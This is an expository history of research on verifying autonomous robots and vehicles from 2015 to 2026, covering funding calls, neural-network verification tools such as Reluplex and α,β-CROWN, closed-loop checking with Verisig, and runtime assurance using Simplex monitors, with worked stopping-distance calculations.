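| Paths: Abbeel and colleagues | Asks how robots can explore safely, and mentions testing as a difficulty for shared online software |
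| Defence: Arkin and Sukhatme | Nothing |
| Transportation: Lee and Pokutta | Calls for methods to test, validate and certify vehicles to rigorous standards |
| Service: Allen and Christensen | Calls for certification and testing that can guarantee performance in everyday settings |
| Healthcare: Hager and Horvitz | Proposes realistic "living labs" for trying out systems |
| Aerial Earth science: Hsieh and colleagues | Calls for research on avoiding collisions, but not on proving that aircraft will avoid them |
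| Construction: Skibniewski and Golparvar-Fard | Proposes simulation to manage risk, and engineering for predictable machines |

None of these eight papers uses the word "verification". The omission is most surprising in the general paper, because its definition of autonomy rules out the usual way of testing automation and the paper offers no replacement. The defence paper also departs from official priorities, since the roadmap that Bornstein had presented included testing and verification and was only three months old.

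The format partly explains this. The authors dated their papers between 23 and 30 June, only weeks after the CCC's request, and had a few pages to interest funders in new capabilities. By contrast, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) has a section on verification, which cites seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. The paper also proposes verifying the designs of AI systems by combining guarantees about their separate parts.

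### The Verified AI agenda

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, supplied much of what the white papers had left out. They wrote the first version in July 2016 for a workshop on AI safety and control, and revised it in October 2017. They started from the three inputs that a verification program needs:

- S, a model of the system
- E, a model of its environment
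- Φ, the property to check

In slides for a 2021 talk, Seshia posed the question "Does S || E satisfy φ?", where || means that the system S and its environment E run together. As in model checking, a "no" usually comes with a counterexample. In the table-leg handover, S is the robot, E is the worker, and φ is the rule that the hand never opens without a grip. Seshia and colleagues identified five challenges in answering this question for systems that learn, and suggested a principle for addressing each.

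Modelling the environment is the first challenge. When engineers verify a circuit, they can use a model that allows its surroundings to do more than they would in practice and still get a useful answer. But if a model of rush-hour traffic lets every car swerve at any moment, the checker will find a crash for any controller. Seshia and colleagues proposed working out assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee Φ, and having the car check that these assumptions still hold as it drives. They also proposed learning models of the environment from data, for example by recording how people behave in driving simulators.

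Writing the specification is even harder, because no one has a formula for what a person looks like in an image and so no one can state exactly what a pedestrian detector must do. Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This avoids the problem at design time, because the objects' positions are known in a simulator. On the road, if the detector misses a pedestrian, the car can't detect that it has come too close.

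They also noted that formal methods and machine learning express goals differently. The handover rule, written in logic, forbids the robot from ever releasing the leg unless the worker is gripping it. A reward allows trade-offs. If the robot in the earlier example believes the worker is gripping with probability *p*, releasing the leg earns 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. Ending the attempt earns nothing, so a robot that maximises reward will release the leg whenever *p* is above about 91%, accepting up to about a 9% risk of dropping it. Seshia and colleagues recommended specification languages that measure how well a system meets a requirement, which would bring the two approaches closer.

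Modelling the system is the third challenge, because a trained network has thousands of parameters or more and may keep changing. Engineers need a simpler model that carries the network's uncertainty through to the final result. For example, the handover robot's 40% chance of a false gaze reading in ten attempts was calculated by assuming a sensor accuracy of exactly 95%. If engineers knew only that the accuracy was between 90% and 97%, the chance would be between 26% and 65%.

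The fourth challenge is computing power. A program cannot settle every such question about systems that mix software with continuous motion, even in principle, so Seshia and colleagues recommended searching for failures as well as proofs. To test the minimum-distance rule, a program can calculate

ρ = (smallest distance during the drive) − (required distance)

and change the simulated traffic to make ρ as small as possible. If ρ falls below zero, the program has found a violation. If it doesn't, the car may still be unsafe, because the search may have missed something. They also wanted programs that generate realistic but varied test images, since tiny changes to an image can make a network label it wrongly.

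Seshia and colleagues wrote that the fifth challenge, building systems that are correct from the start, was perhaps the toughest. In one method, a learning program proposes a component, a second program searches for a counterexample, and the first uses that counterexample to improve its next proposal. They doubted that this method could produce a complete driverless car, and recommended adding checks and a verified backup for use on the road.

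Their agenda also addresses safe exploration, which Abbeel and colleagues had mentioned in one sentence. Engineers would calculate in advance a set of states from which the robot can stay safe, and the learning program would experiment only within that set. The handover robot, for example, could practise with a padded leg just above a cushion. The calculation requires a good enough model of the robot, but learning is most attractive when engineers lack one.

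Seshia and colleagues reported that they had extracted usable assumptions only in simple cases, and they described one of their main methods for generating tests as still in its infancy. Their group later turned parts of the agenda into software, including the toolkit described in *VERIFAI* (2019). In July 2022 a revised version of the agenda appeared as *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine read across computer science. By then, other researchers had developed algorithms that prove properties of neural networks directly.

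### From the white papers to a funding call

The National Science Foundation's *Smart and Autonomous Systems* (2016) offered about $16.5 million for 25 to 40 projects. The call described autonomous machines as "intelligent physical systems" and asked for research on five qualities:

- Cognizant: the system knows its own abilities and limits, such as a car that recognises when conditions are unsuitable for driving itself.
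- Taskable: it can turn a vague instruction into a plan.
- Reflective: it monitors itself, repairs faults and learns from experience.
- Ethical: it takes social and legal rules into account, such as a drone that turns off its camera when it points into a home.
- Knowledge-rich: it can reason with several kinds of knowledge, including common sense.

Hager and colleagues had asked for systems that assess, diagnose and repair themselves, and Abbeel and colleagues for robots that learn from instruction and respect local rules. The NSF's programme clearly resembles these proposals, but that doesn't prove they influenced it. The programme description does not cite the white papers, and Wright's CCC blog post, *NSF Smart and Autonomous Systems Program* (2016), mentioned the call and the papers together without claiming that one had led to the other. The white papers were probably one influence among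 several, since the NSF also had other advice. In January 2015 it had paid for a workshop to draw up recommendations for funders, which Amato, Koenig and Shell announced in *Research Issues at the Boundary of AI and Robotics*. That October, a Department of Defense workshop discussed future directions in "intelligent physical systems", the same term the NSF would use.

The NSF mentions verification in the call only where it explains how a separate programme, on networked physical systems, differs from this one. It did ask for "quantifiable confidence" that a system would carry out an instruction correctly, but a researcher who mainly wanted to prove a robot safe would probably have applied to the other programme. A summary of the National Science Foundation's *Workshop on Future Directions in Cyber-Physical Systems, Robotics, and Autonomy* (2018) describes a similar division. Researchers on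 networked physical systems had concentrated on formal guarantees, while those in the National Robotics Initiative had worked on putting robots among people.

When the NSF revised the call in 2018, it cut the budget to $12 million, replaced "reflective" with "adaptive" and made knowledge a requirement for all projects instead of a separate theme. It also asked larger projects for controlled experiments with stated hypotheses and statistical analysis. The last deadline was in June 2020.

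### Which expectations lasted

The main expectation, that autonomous systems would learn much of what they do, has held up well. By 2025 the National Academies had devoted a study to machine learning in safety-critical systems, and the NSF had a programme on the safety of systems with learned components. But Abbeel and colleagues underestimated how important supervised learning would remain. A driverless car still needs a component that labels what appears in its camera images, and Seshia's 2021 slides cite accidents, some fatal, that may have involved failures of such components.

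Lee and Pokutta reported that most carmakers expected "combined function automation" by 2020. The US road-safety regulator used this term for cars that control at least two functions together, such as speed and lane position, while the driver supervises. Such cars were on sale well before 2020. Lee and Pokutta also cited a much bolder forecast, that about 75% of vehicles will be autonomous by 2040, which cannot yet be checked.

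Allen and Christensen thought that robust, trustworthy service robots were achievable within 5 to 10 years, given focus and funding, a period that ended in 2025. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that sense and act in the physical world, still describes the autonomy of practical systems as typically bounded by limits on their authority and safety. This description suggests that general-purpose household helpers are taking longer to develop than their supporters hoped in 2015.

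Cloud robotics faded sooner as a separate priority. The NSF did not make it a theme in 2016, although it kept the idea that robots should learn from one another's experience. Machine ethics had more official support at first, as one of the NSF's five themes and then one of four, but the 2026 federal budget document does not include it among the aims for robotics.

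## 2017 to 2019: proving properties of systems that contain neural networks

When Seshia and colleagues wrote their agenda in 2016, the specialised tools for proving properties of neural networks could handle at most about 20 neurons, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues noted in *Reluplex* (2017). Within a year, Katz and Barrett's group used their own program to prove properties of networks with 300 neurons. By 2019, another program could trace how a small network's decisions affected the motion of the vehicle it controlled.

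### Why older proof methods fail on a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

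ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Model checking works through a finite list of states, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so there is no such list. Engineers also can't prove a network correct piece by piece, because no one can specify what a single weight should do. Linear programming, a technique from the 1940s, handles continuous quantities well. It finds values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, or shows that none exist. But it can't directly handle a ReLU, which bends at zero and so isn't linear.

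A very small network shows the difficulty. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which lie between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose an engineer must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to work out a range for each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the limit, because the two neurons can't both reach 1 at once. That would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. The output is the distance between the two inputs, so its maximum is 1.

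The engineer can get a proof by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The network is linear within each case, so linear programming works again. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so it never exceeds 1.5.

A neuron is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Each undecided neuron doubles the possible number of cases, so *n* of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. In the small network, two neurons gave only two useful cases instead of four, because one input is always the negative of the other. But in a network where *n* separate inputs between −1 and 1 each feed their own neuron, all 2ⁿ combinations occur. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, another form of state explosion.

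Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding counterexamples in every network would also solve a huge family of other hard problems. Their proof starts from one of these, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute whether that condition holds:

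1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the results for all the conditions, so determining whether its output can reach the number of conditions is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

NP-completeness alone doesn't show that the hardest cases must take exponential time. It also concerns only the worst cases, so a program may still handle many practical networks quickly.

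### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, to networks with ReLUs. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it. It temporarily allows pairs of values that violate the ReLU function, then repairs these violations one at a time.

Katz and colleagues illustrated this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the small network above with x in place of x₁ − x₂. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at zero:

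1. The output is too low, so the program sets it to 0.5.
2. The two neurons' results must add up to the output, so it raises the first neuron's result to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's input is still 0, which no longer matches its result. The program raises that input to 0.5.
4. This input equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second neuron's input is −x, so it becomes −0.5. The ReLU of −0.5 is 0, which matches the second neuron's result.

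All the values are now consistent, and the program has found its answer, x = 0.5, without splitting into cases. To prove a safety property, engineers use the program to search for an input that violates it. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable, which often shows that a neuron is always on or always off. In many runs, splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others.

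The main test case was an early version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft computers. They found that 45 neural networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points.

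Katz and colleagues first put eight simple questions to Reluplex and five existing solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three. Two of the four general-purpose logic solvers answered two each, and the others answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds. Harder questions followed, including these:

| Required behaviour | Networks | Result |
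|---|---:|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
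| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The proofs for the first row took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, so the fault was in the requirement. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

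Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness. A network is robust at an input x, for changes up to δ, if it gives the same advice for every x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. At one test point they proved this for δ = 0.01 in six seconds, but the proof for δ = 0.1 took four hours. At another point the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05.

These proofs have two weaknesses. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It monitors the rounding error but cannot guarantee that the error never affects an answer. The proofs also cover only the advice, and do not show that two aircraft will miss each other if one of them follows it.

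### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Other programs try to avoid most of this searching by calculating limits on the output directly. The method is called *bound propagation*. Its simplest form is the range calculation that gave a maximum of 2 for the small network. A better form carries linear formulas from layer to layer, so that it keeps track of how the neurons are related. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a straight line drawn above the ReLU gives

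ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For both neurons in the small network, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the two limits gives

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the program proves the 1.5 limit without splitting. It also needs a line below each undecided ReLU. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and the program can adjust the slopes to get the tightest result.

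In larger networks, each straight line leaves some slack, and the slack builds up over the layers. If the calculated maximum is above the limit, the network may be unsafe or the estimate may just be loose. *Branch and bound* settles which:

1. Calculate a maximum for the output. If it is within the limit, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for an input that breaks the limit. For instance, if the limit for the small network were 0.9, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would break it.
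3. If the search finds nothing, choose an undecided neuron and split the problem in two, with the neuron on in one half and off in the other.
4. Repeat for each half, and discard any part whose maximum is within the limit.

Each split also tightens the ranges of other neurons and may leave only one possible case for some of them. The method may still have to examine all 2ⁿ cases, but it often discards large groups of them early. For networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, a program can split the input ranges instead of splitting on neurons.

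The two methods suit graphics processors, which can work on many subproblems at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best programs combine the two methods. The competition, held every year since 2020, still includes the ACAS Xu networks and their ten original properties, which make 186 questions. In 2026, each question had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three programs answered all 186, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. Better hardware explains only part of the improvement since 2017.

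### Verifying a controller together with its vehicle

A proof about advice or steering commands is of limited use unless it also covers the closed loop, in which the vehicle moves, its sensors give new readings, and the network responds to them. In *Verisig* (2018), presented at a conference in 2019, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues developed a method for checking the whole loop.

Engineers already had programs for *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, such as a car that stops when it hits a barrier. Ivanov and colleagues found a way to turn a network into a hybrid system too. Instead of ReLUs they used networks with a smooth activation function, the sigmoid:

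σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

To calculate σ(x), they introduced an artificial time *t* and the function g(t) = σ(tx). It starts at g(0) = 0.5 and changes at the rate

dg/dt = x g (1 − g)

At t = 1, g is exactly σ(x). For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. Each layer therefore becomes one mode that lasts one unit of artificial time, and the network's equations have the same form as the vehicle's.

An existing program, Flow\*, then uses *reachability analysis* to calculate a set that contains every state the combined system can reach from a range of starting points. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for all those starting points. Flow\* approximates the motion, which makes the set slightly too large, so an unsafe state in the set doesn't prove that an accident can happen.

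The first trial used Mountain Car, a standard task in reinforcement learning. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill must reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for using its engine. Researchers usually consider the task solved if a controller averages at least 90 points over 100 random starts. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that their controller, with two layers of 16 neurons, would earn at least 90 points from every permitted starting position.

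They divided the starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 ranges. The proof succeeded for 12 of them, taking 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed for the range from −0.6 to −0.59, and the car scored only 88 when they started it at −0.6. The failed range covers 5% of the starting positions, so a few slightly low scores there would barely affect the usual average.

In the second trial, a network with two layers of 20 neurons flew a model of a small drone between obstacles. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the drone would stay within 32 centimetres of its planned path for 30 steps, and so miss the obstacles. They divided the starting area into 16 parts, and each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes. The network chose one of eight actions at every step, so the program had to follow every sequence of choices possible from each part.

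Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with a method that replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces and gives the result to an optimisation program. This method was faster for small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. They also showed that, under mild conditions, a computer can always settle questions about the outputs of a sigmoid network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the same result depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory.

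Both trials assumed accurate equations for the vehicle, and both controllers received a few clean numbers such as position and speed. A robot with a camera is much harder to verify this way. For the table-leg handover, engineers would need equations for how the worker moves and how those movements change the camera image.

Closed-loop verification now has its own category in another annual competition. Sasaki (2026) describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which tests only what a network does with a single input, not how a whole system behaves over time. Four programs took part in 2026.

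### DARPA's programme and the underwater vehicle

DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund Verisig. The agency's Assured Autonomy programme aimed at what it called continual assurance. Engineers would gather evidence of safety while designing a system with learning-enabled components, then keep checking and updating that evidence while the system was in use. The National Academies credit the programme with a pivotal role in advancing the verification of such systems.

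One of its case studies was an underwater vehicle, based on the low-cost BlueROV robot, that follows a pipe or cable on the seabed to inspect it while avoiding obstacles. Farrell and colleagues describe why this is difficult. The vehicle has no GPS and little contact with the surface, currents push it off course, and it perceives its surroundings by sonar. Its equations of motion are only partly known, so the accurate model that Verisig relies on isn't available.

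The researchers verified the neural networks that label the parts of a sonar image and some aspects of the closed loop. They used simulation to check their models and repeated reachability calculations during operation to account for uncertainty about the water. They also used runtime monitors, which are programs that check the vehicle while it operates. Formal verification covered parts of the vehicle, and the case for the safety of the whole vehicle also relied on other evidence.

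### How far the methods have come

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that verification methods were "orders of magnitude behind current state-of-the-art perception models", because researchers tested them mainly on collections of small images. They said that some small networks need an extremely precise analysis, medium-sized ones require splitting the problem into too many cases, and large ones need too much memory. They also thought it infeasible to extend existing methods to foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks behind products such as chatbots.

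This assessment relied on the 2023 competition, so the 2026 results are a useful check. Thirteen programs took part. In the main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the image networks were:

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
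| TinyImageNet, small images in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The National Academies had cited VGG-16 as a network whose size made it difficult to verify, and α,β-CROWN now answers every question about it. But VGG-16 dates from 2014, and some of the questions allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, a newer design, are much harder to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary images correctly. To include an object detector, the test's organisers replaced most of YOLOv2, a 2017 design, with a much smaller network. For traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no program proved any network robust. The programs have improved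 quickly, but the networks they can verify are still far from those a modern driverless car would use.

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that labels 83.5% of small test images correctly, and provably keeps the correct label for 66% of them when every pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a similar network labels 57.2% correctly and provably keeps the correct label for only 35.5%.

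Verification programs can themselves be faulty. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the organisers of that test had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the test would rarely expose a false proof. On a different set of 72 questions, ACT received seven penalties. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every program to produce a proof that can be checked separately.

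The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and received no penalties. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### Fog, rain and the choice of property

Most of the questions about images concern local robustness. For the vision transformers, the label must stay the same when each pixel changes by as much as one step out of 255. This property makes sense if an attacker might make tiny changes to an image. The National Academies object that changes in the weather matter more in most safety applications, and that simple changes to pixels often cannot describe them.

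Fog shows why. As a rough approximation, it mixes each pixel's brightness p with a light grey, say 200:

new brightness = (1 − t) p + 200 t

With t = 0.3, a black pixel goes from 0 to 60, far more than one step. An engineer could allow every pixel to change by up to 60 steps, but this would also include a vast number of images that no weather could produce. The network would probably fail on some of them, and the engineer would learn nothing about fog from those failures.

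In this formula only t varies, so the engineer could add it to the front of the network and check every t from 0 to 0.3. Rain on a lens or glare from a wet road has no such simple formula. The National Academies suggest using a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to learn these changes from examples. The generative model G takes a clear image x and a few numbers z that control the change. The engineer then tries to prove that

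classifier(G(x, z)) = correct label

for every z in a chosen range. Because G is also a neural network, the engineer can join it to the classifier and use the same algorithms as before.

VNN-COMP already includes several tests of this kind. In one, a generative model slants handwritten digits, and a classifier must still recognise them. Six programs solved all 72 problems, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. In another, a generative model produces a camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network must estimate the distance correctly. The two best programs solved 20 of the 21 problems, but 12 of their results were counterexamples. A third test joins a generative model to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and nine programs solved all 60 of its problems.

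These results show that the reply works for small networks, but each proof covers only the images that the generative model can produce. If the model learned from pictures of light mist, a proof for every z could still leave out thick fog. Engineers would have to compare the model's images with photographs from the roads where the car will drive, and no proof about the two networks can replace that comparison. The car would also need to detect, while driving, fog thicker than the proof covered.

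## 2019 to 2020: the Assured Autonomy workshops and checking systems while they run

In October 2019, the CCC opened a series of three workshops on autonomous systems that engineers cannot fully verify before use. For example, a car that meets thicker fog than its safety proof covers has to detect this while driving and respond safely. In the resulting report, Topcu and colleagues recommended that engineers keep checking a system's assumptions for as long as it operates.

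The safety panel at the first workshop began with the weaknesses of existing tests. For conventional aircraft software, engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. A neural network runs the same code whatever the input. Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues point out in *Panel Summaries and Notes* that a single test can therefore satisfy the coverage rules while revealing almost nothing about whether the network labels its inputs correctly. The panel wanted autonomous systems to carry monitors that detect invalid assumptions. For systems that nobody can show are safe enough, the panel suggested *runtime assurance*, which keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits during operation.

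### The participants and the thirteen findings

Federal officials had asked for the workshops. Topcu and colleagues list 75 people who attended at least one, and more than a third of them worked for federal agencies or the armed services. Only three are listed under companies, which were Rockwell Collins (aircraft electronics), Galois (software) and OpenAI. The Computing Research Association (CRA) page for the second workshop, *Assured Autonomy Workshop #2*, also lists one discussion leader under nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, but the final report lists that person under a university. The workshops covered mobility, defence, health, civilian infrastructure and space, so the companies that build most of the systems in these fields had little part in the agenda.

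The thirteen findings fall into four groups:

- The case for assurance: autonomy can do no good without it.
- Technical problems: autonomous systems have many kinds of vulnerability, and open surroundings make every technical problem harder. An argument for assurance holds only in its context and needs renewing. Existing practices need a major rethink, and researchers need ways to measure progress.
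- People and society: autonomy should strengthen people's abilities. It brings economic opportunities and difficulties, and it will affect some groups more than others.
- Organisation: research has to cross disciplines, and universities, companies, regulators and the public need closer links. Education needs a redesign, and the country needs a national research strategy.

The agenda in CRA's *Assured Autonomy #3* gave groups half an hour to discuss all the findings, so the organisers probably shaped the findings more than the other participants did.

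The first finding is too strong. Topcu and colleagues warned in the slides for the talk that too much assurance may stifle innovation, and the safety panel noted that keeping autonomous systems out of use can also lead to deaths. The panel cited an estimate of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable medical errors, which it thought autonomous systems could greatly reduce. The notes contain no evidence for that reduction, but the general point is sound.

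The finding about vulnerabilities is better supported. Software for autonomous vehicles often relies on large image-processing libraries written by other people, and researchers have found security holes in them. An attacker could use these holes to alter the vehicle's sensor data or run their own code. A correct proof about the vehicle's neural network would not prevent either attack.

On education, Topcu and colleagues relied on a survey about aerospace autonomy with 132 responses from universities, companies and government. Between 80 and 90% of respondents from companies and government saw an urgent need for graduates with a background in autonomy, and only 30% were confident that new recruits were ready for the work. Academics ranked machine learning as the most important topic, while employers put more weight on safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification. The report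 also has chapters on human-machine teamwork and on certification, which Topcu and colleagues considered at best in its infancy.

### What became of the recommendations

Topcu and colleagues' main recommendation was a "network of institutes on autonomy". It would bring disciplines together, connect universities with companies and agencies, and give the public and policymakers objective information. Research funders would coordinate its creation, and NITRD and the CRA would set up a working group to plan the network and campaign for it. The recommendation did not specify a budget, number of institutes or deadline.

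The nearest equivalent is a network of institutes for artificial intelligence in general. According to NITRD's *FY25 National AI Institutes*, the NSF, the Department of Agriculture and their partners had funded 25 institutes. In July 2025, NSF (2025) announced another $100 million, funded jointly with two companies, for five institutes and a central hub. The topics listed in CPS-VO's *NSF Invests $100M in New National AI Research Institutes* include the foundations of machine learning, group work in schools, the design of molecules, and AI assistants. The institute for assistants studies safety, but its subject is not closely related to robots and vehicles. An earlier NSF call invited proposals on astronomy, materials and "strengthening AI". These institutes do some of what Topcu and colleagues wanted from a network, such as linking disciplines, but their themes do not include assuring autonomous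 systems.

The national strategy hasn't appeared either. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) mentions assured autonomy as an emphasis within one research area, under the heading of networked physical systems. The President's 2026 request would cut NSF spending under that heading from $129.9 million to $37 million.

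In September 2026 the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, described US researchers and companies as still looking for a cohesive national strategy. Its Robohub article, *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026), is mostly about making robots in the United States. It also gives the Pentagon's budget request for autonomous systems in 2026 as $13.4 billion, so the government is still interested in autonomy.

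### From one proof to repeated checks

Engineers traditionally "design, verify, and deploy" a system. This works if what they knew when they verified the system stays true, but a system that learns will change, and so will its surroundings. The 2020 report by Topcu and colleagues proposed that engineers instead "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design", a change that needed no new institute.

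For a warehouse robot that must stop before it reaches a person, the new sequence could look like this:

1. The engineers write down an assumption, for example that the robot can slow down by at least 2 metres per second every second.
2. They prove that the robot stops in time if the assumption is true.
3. In use, the robot measures how quickly it slows down each time it brakes.
4. If the measurements fall below the limit, the robot reduces its speed until the proof applies again.
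5. The engineers find the cause, change the design or the assumption, and repeat the proof.

These steps had precedents. The National Research Council had suggested in 2014 that regulators might have to keep monitoring a system after certifying it, Seshia and colleagues had proposed that a car check its assumptions while driving, and DARPA was already funding "continual assurance". Topcu and colleagues made repeated checks the normal procedure.

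They also expected engineers to need several methods for one machine. An engineer may be able to prove that the robot's control software responds correctly to a person, but the evidence about the network that detects people can only be statistical. If the network detects a person in time in 99.9% of test encounters, the guarantee for the whole robot is 99.9%, even with a complete proof about the controller, and it holds only if the test encounters resemble those in the warehouse. Topcu and colleagues asked for methods that combine such partial guarantees, and noted that any checks in use must fit the machine's limits on computing power, electricity and heat.

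### A main controller, a backup and a monitor

A monitor that only raises an alarm is of little help when a robot is a second away from a collision. The usual solution is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

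- The main controller performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. It may be a neural network.
- The backup controller is simple and handles dangerous situations.
- The monitor decides which of the two controls the machine.

At each step, the monitor takes the main controller's command, predicts the state that would follow, and checks whether that state is safe. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

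command = u_main, if next(x, u_main) is in C
command = u_backup, otherwise

Here x is the present state, next(x, u) is the predicted state after command u, and C is the set of safe states. C should contain only states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. This excludes collisions and also states in which no command can prevent one, such as when a robot is moving at full speed 10 centimetres from a person.

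*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents some fighter aircraft from flying into the ground by taking over from the pilot and performing a predefined backup manoeuvre, a roll and pull. The same arrangement works when a neural network or any other complicated controller replaces the human pilot, because the monitor only needs the controller's commands.

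Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which they can keep small. The method limits how much the main controller may do, which is also the purpose *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives for it. It doesn't by itself make that controller any safer. The 2026 research agenda makes Simplex the basis of its runtime layer and cites discussions at a Shonan meeting, one of a series of research seminars in Japan, where participants favoured verified limits on behaviour because complete verification of realistic systems was still not feasible.

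### The distance a robot needs to stop

Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The monitor needs the distance from a person at which the robot must begin to stop.

During the reaction time the robot covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres. Braking takes another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre, so the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the monitor has to allow 1.5 metres.

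That distance, 1.5 metres, is enough if the person stands still. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 2 / 2 = 1 second to brake. In that time, someone approaching at a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 metres, so the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.5 + 1.92 = 3.42 metres away. More than half of this distance is due to the person's movement.

With speed v, reaction time t, braking a, sensor error e and walking speed u, the general formula is:

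distance = vt + v²/(2a) + e + u(t + v/a)

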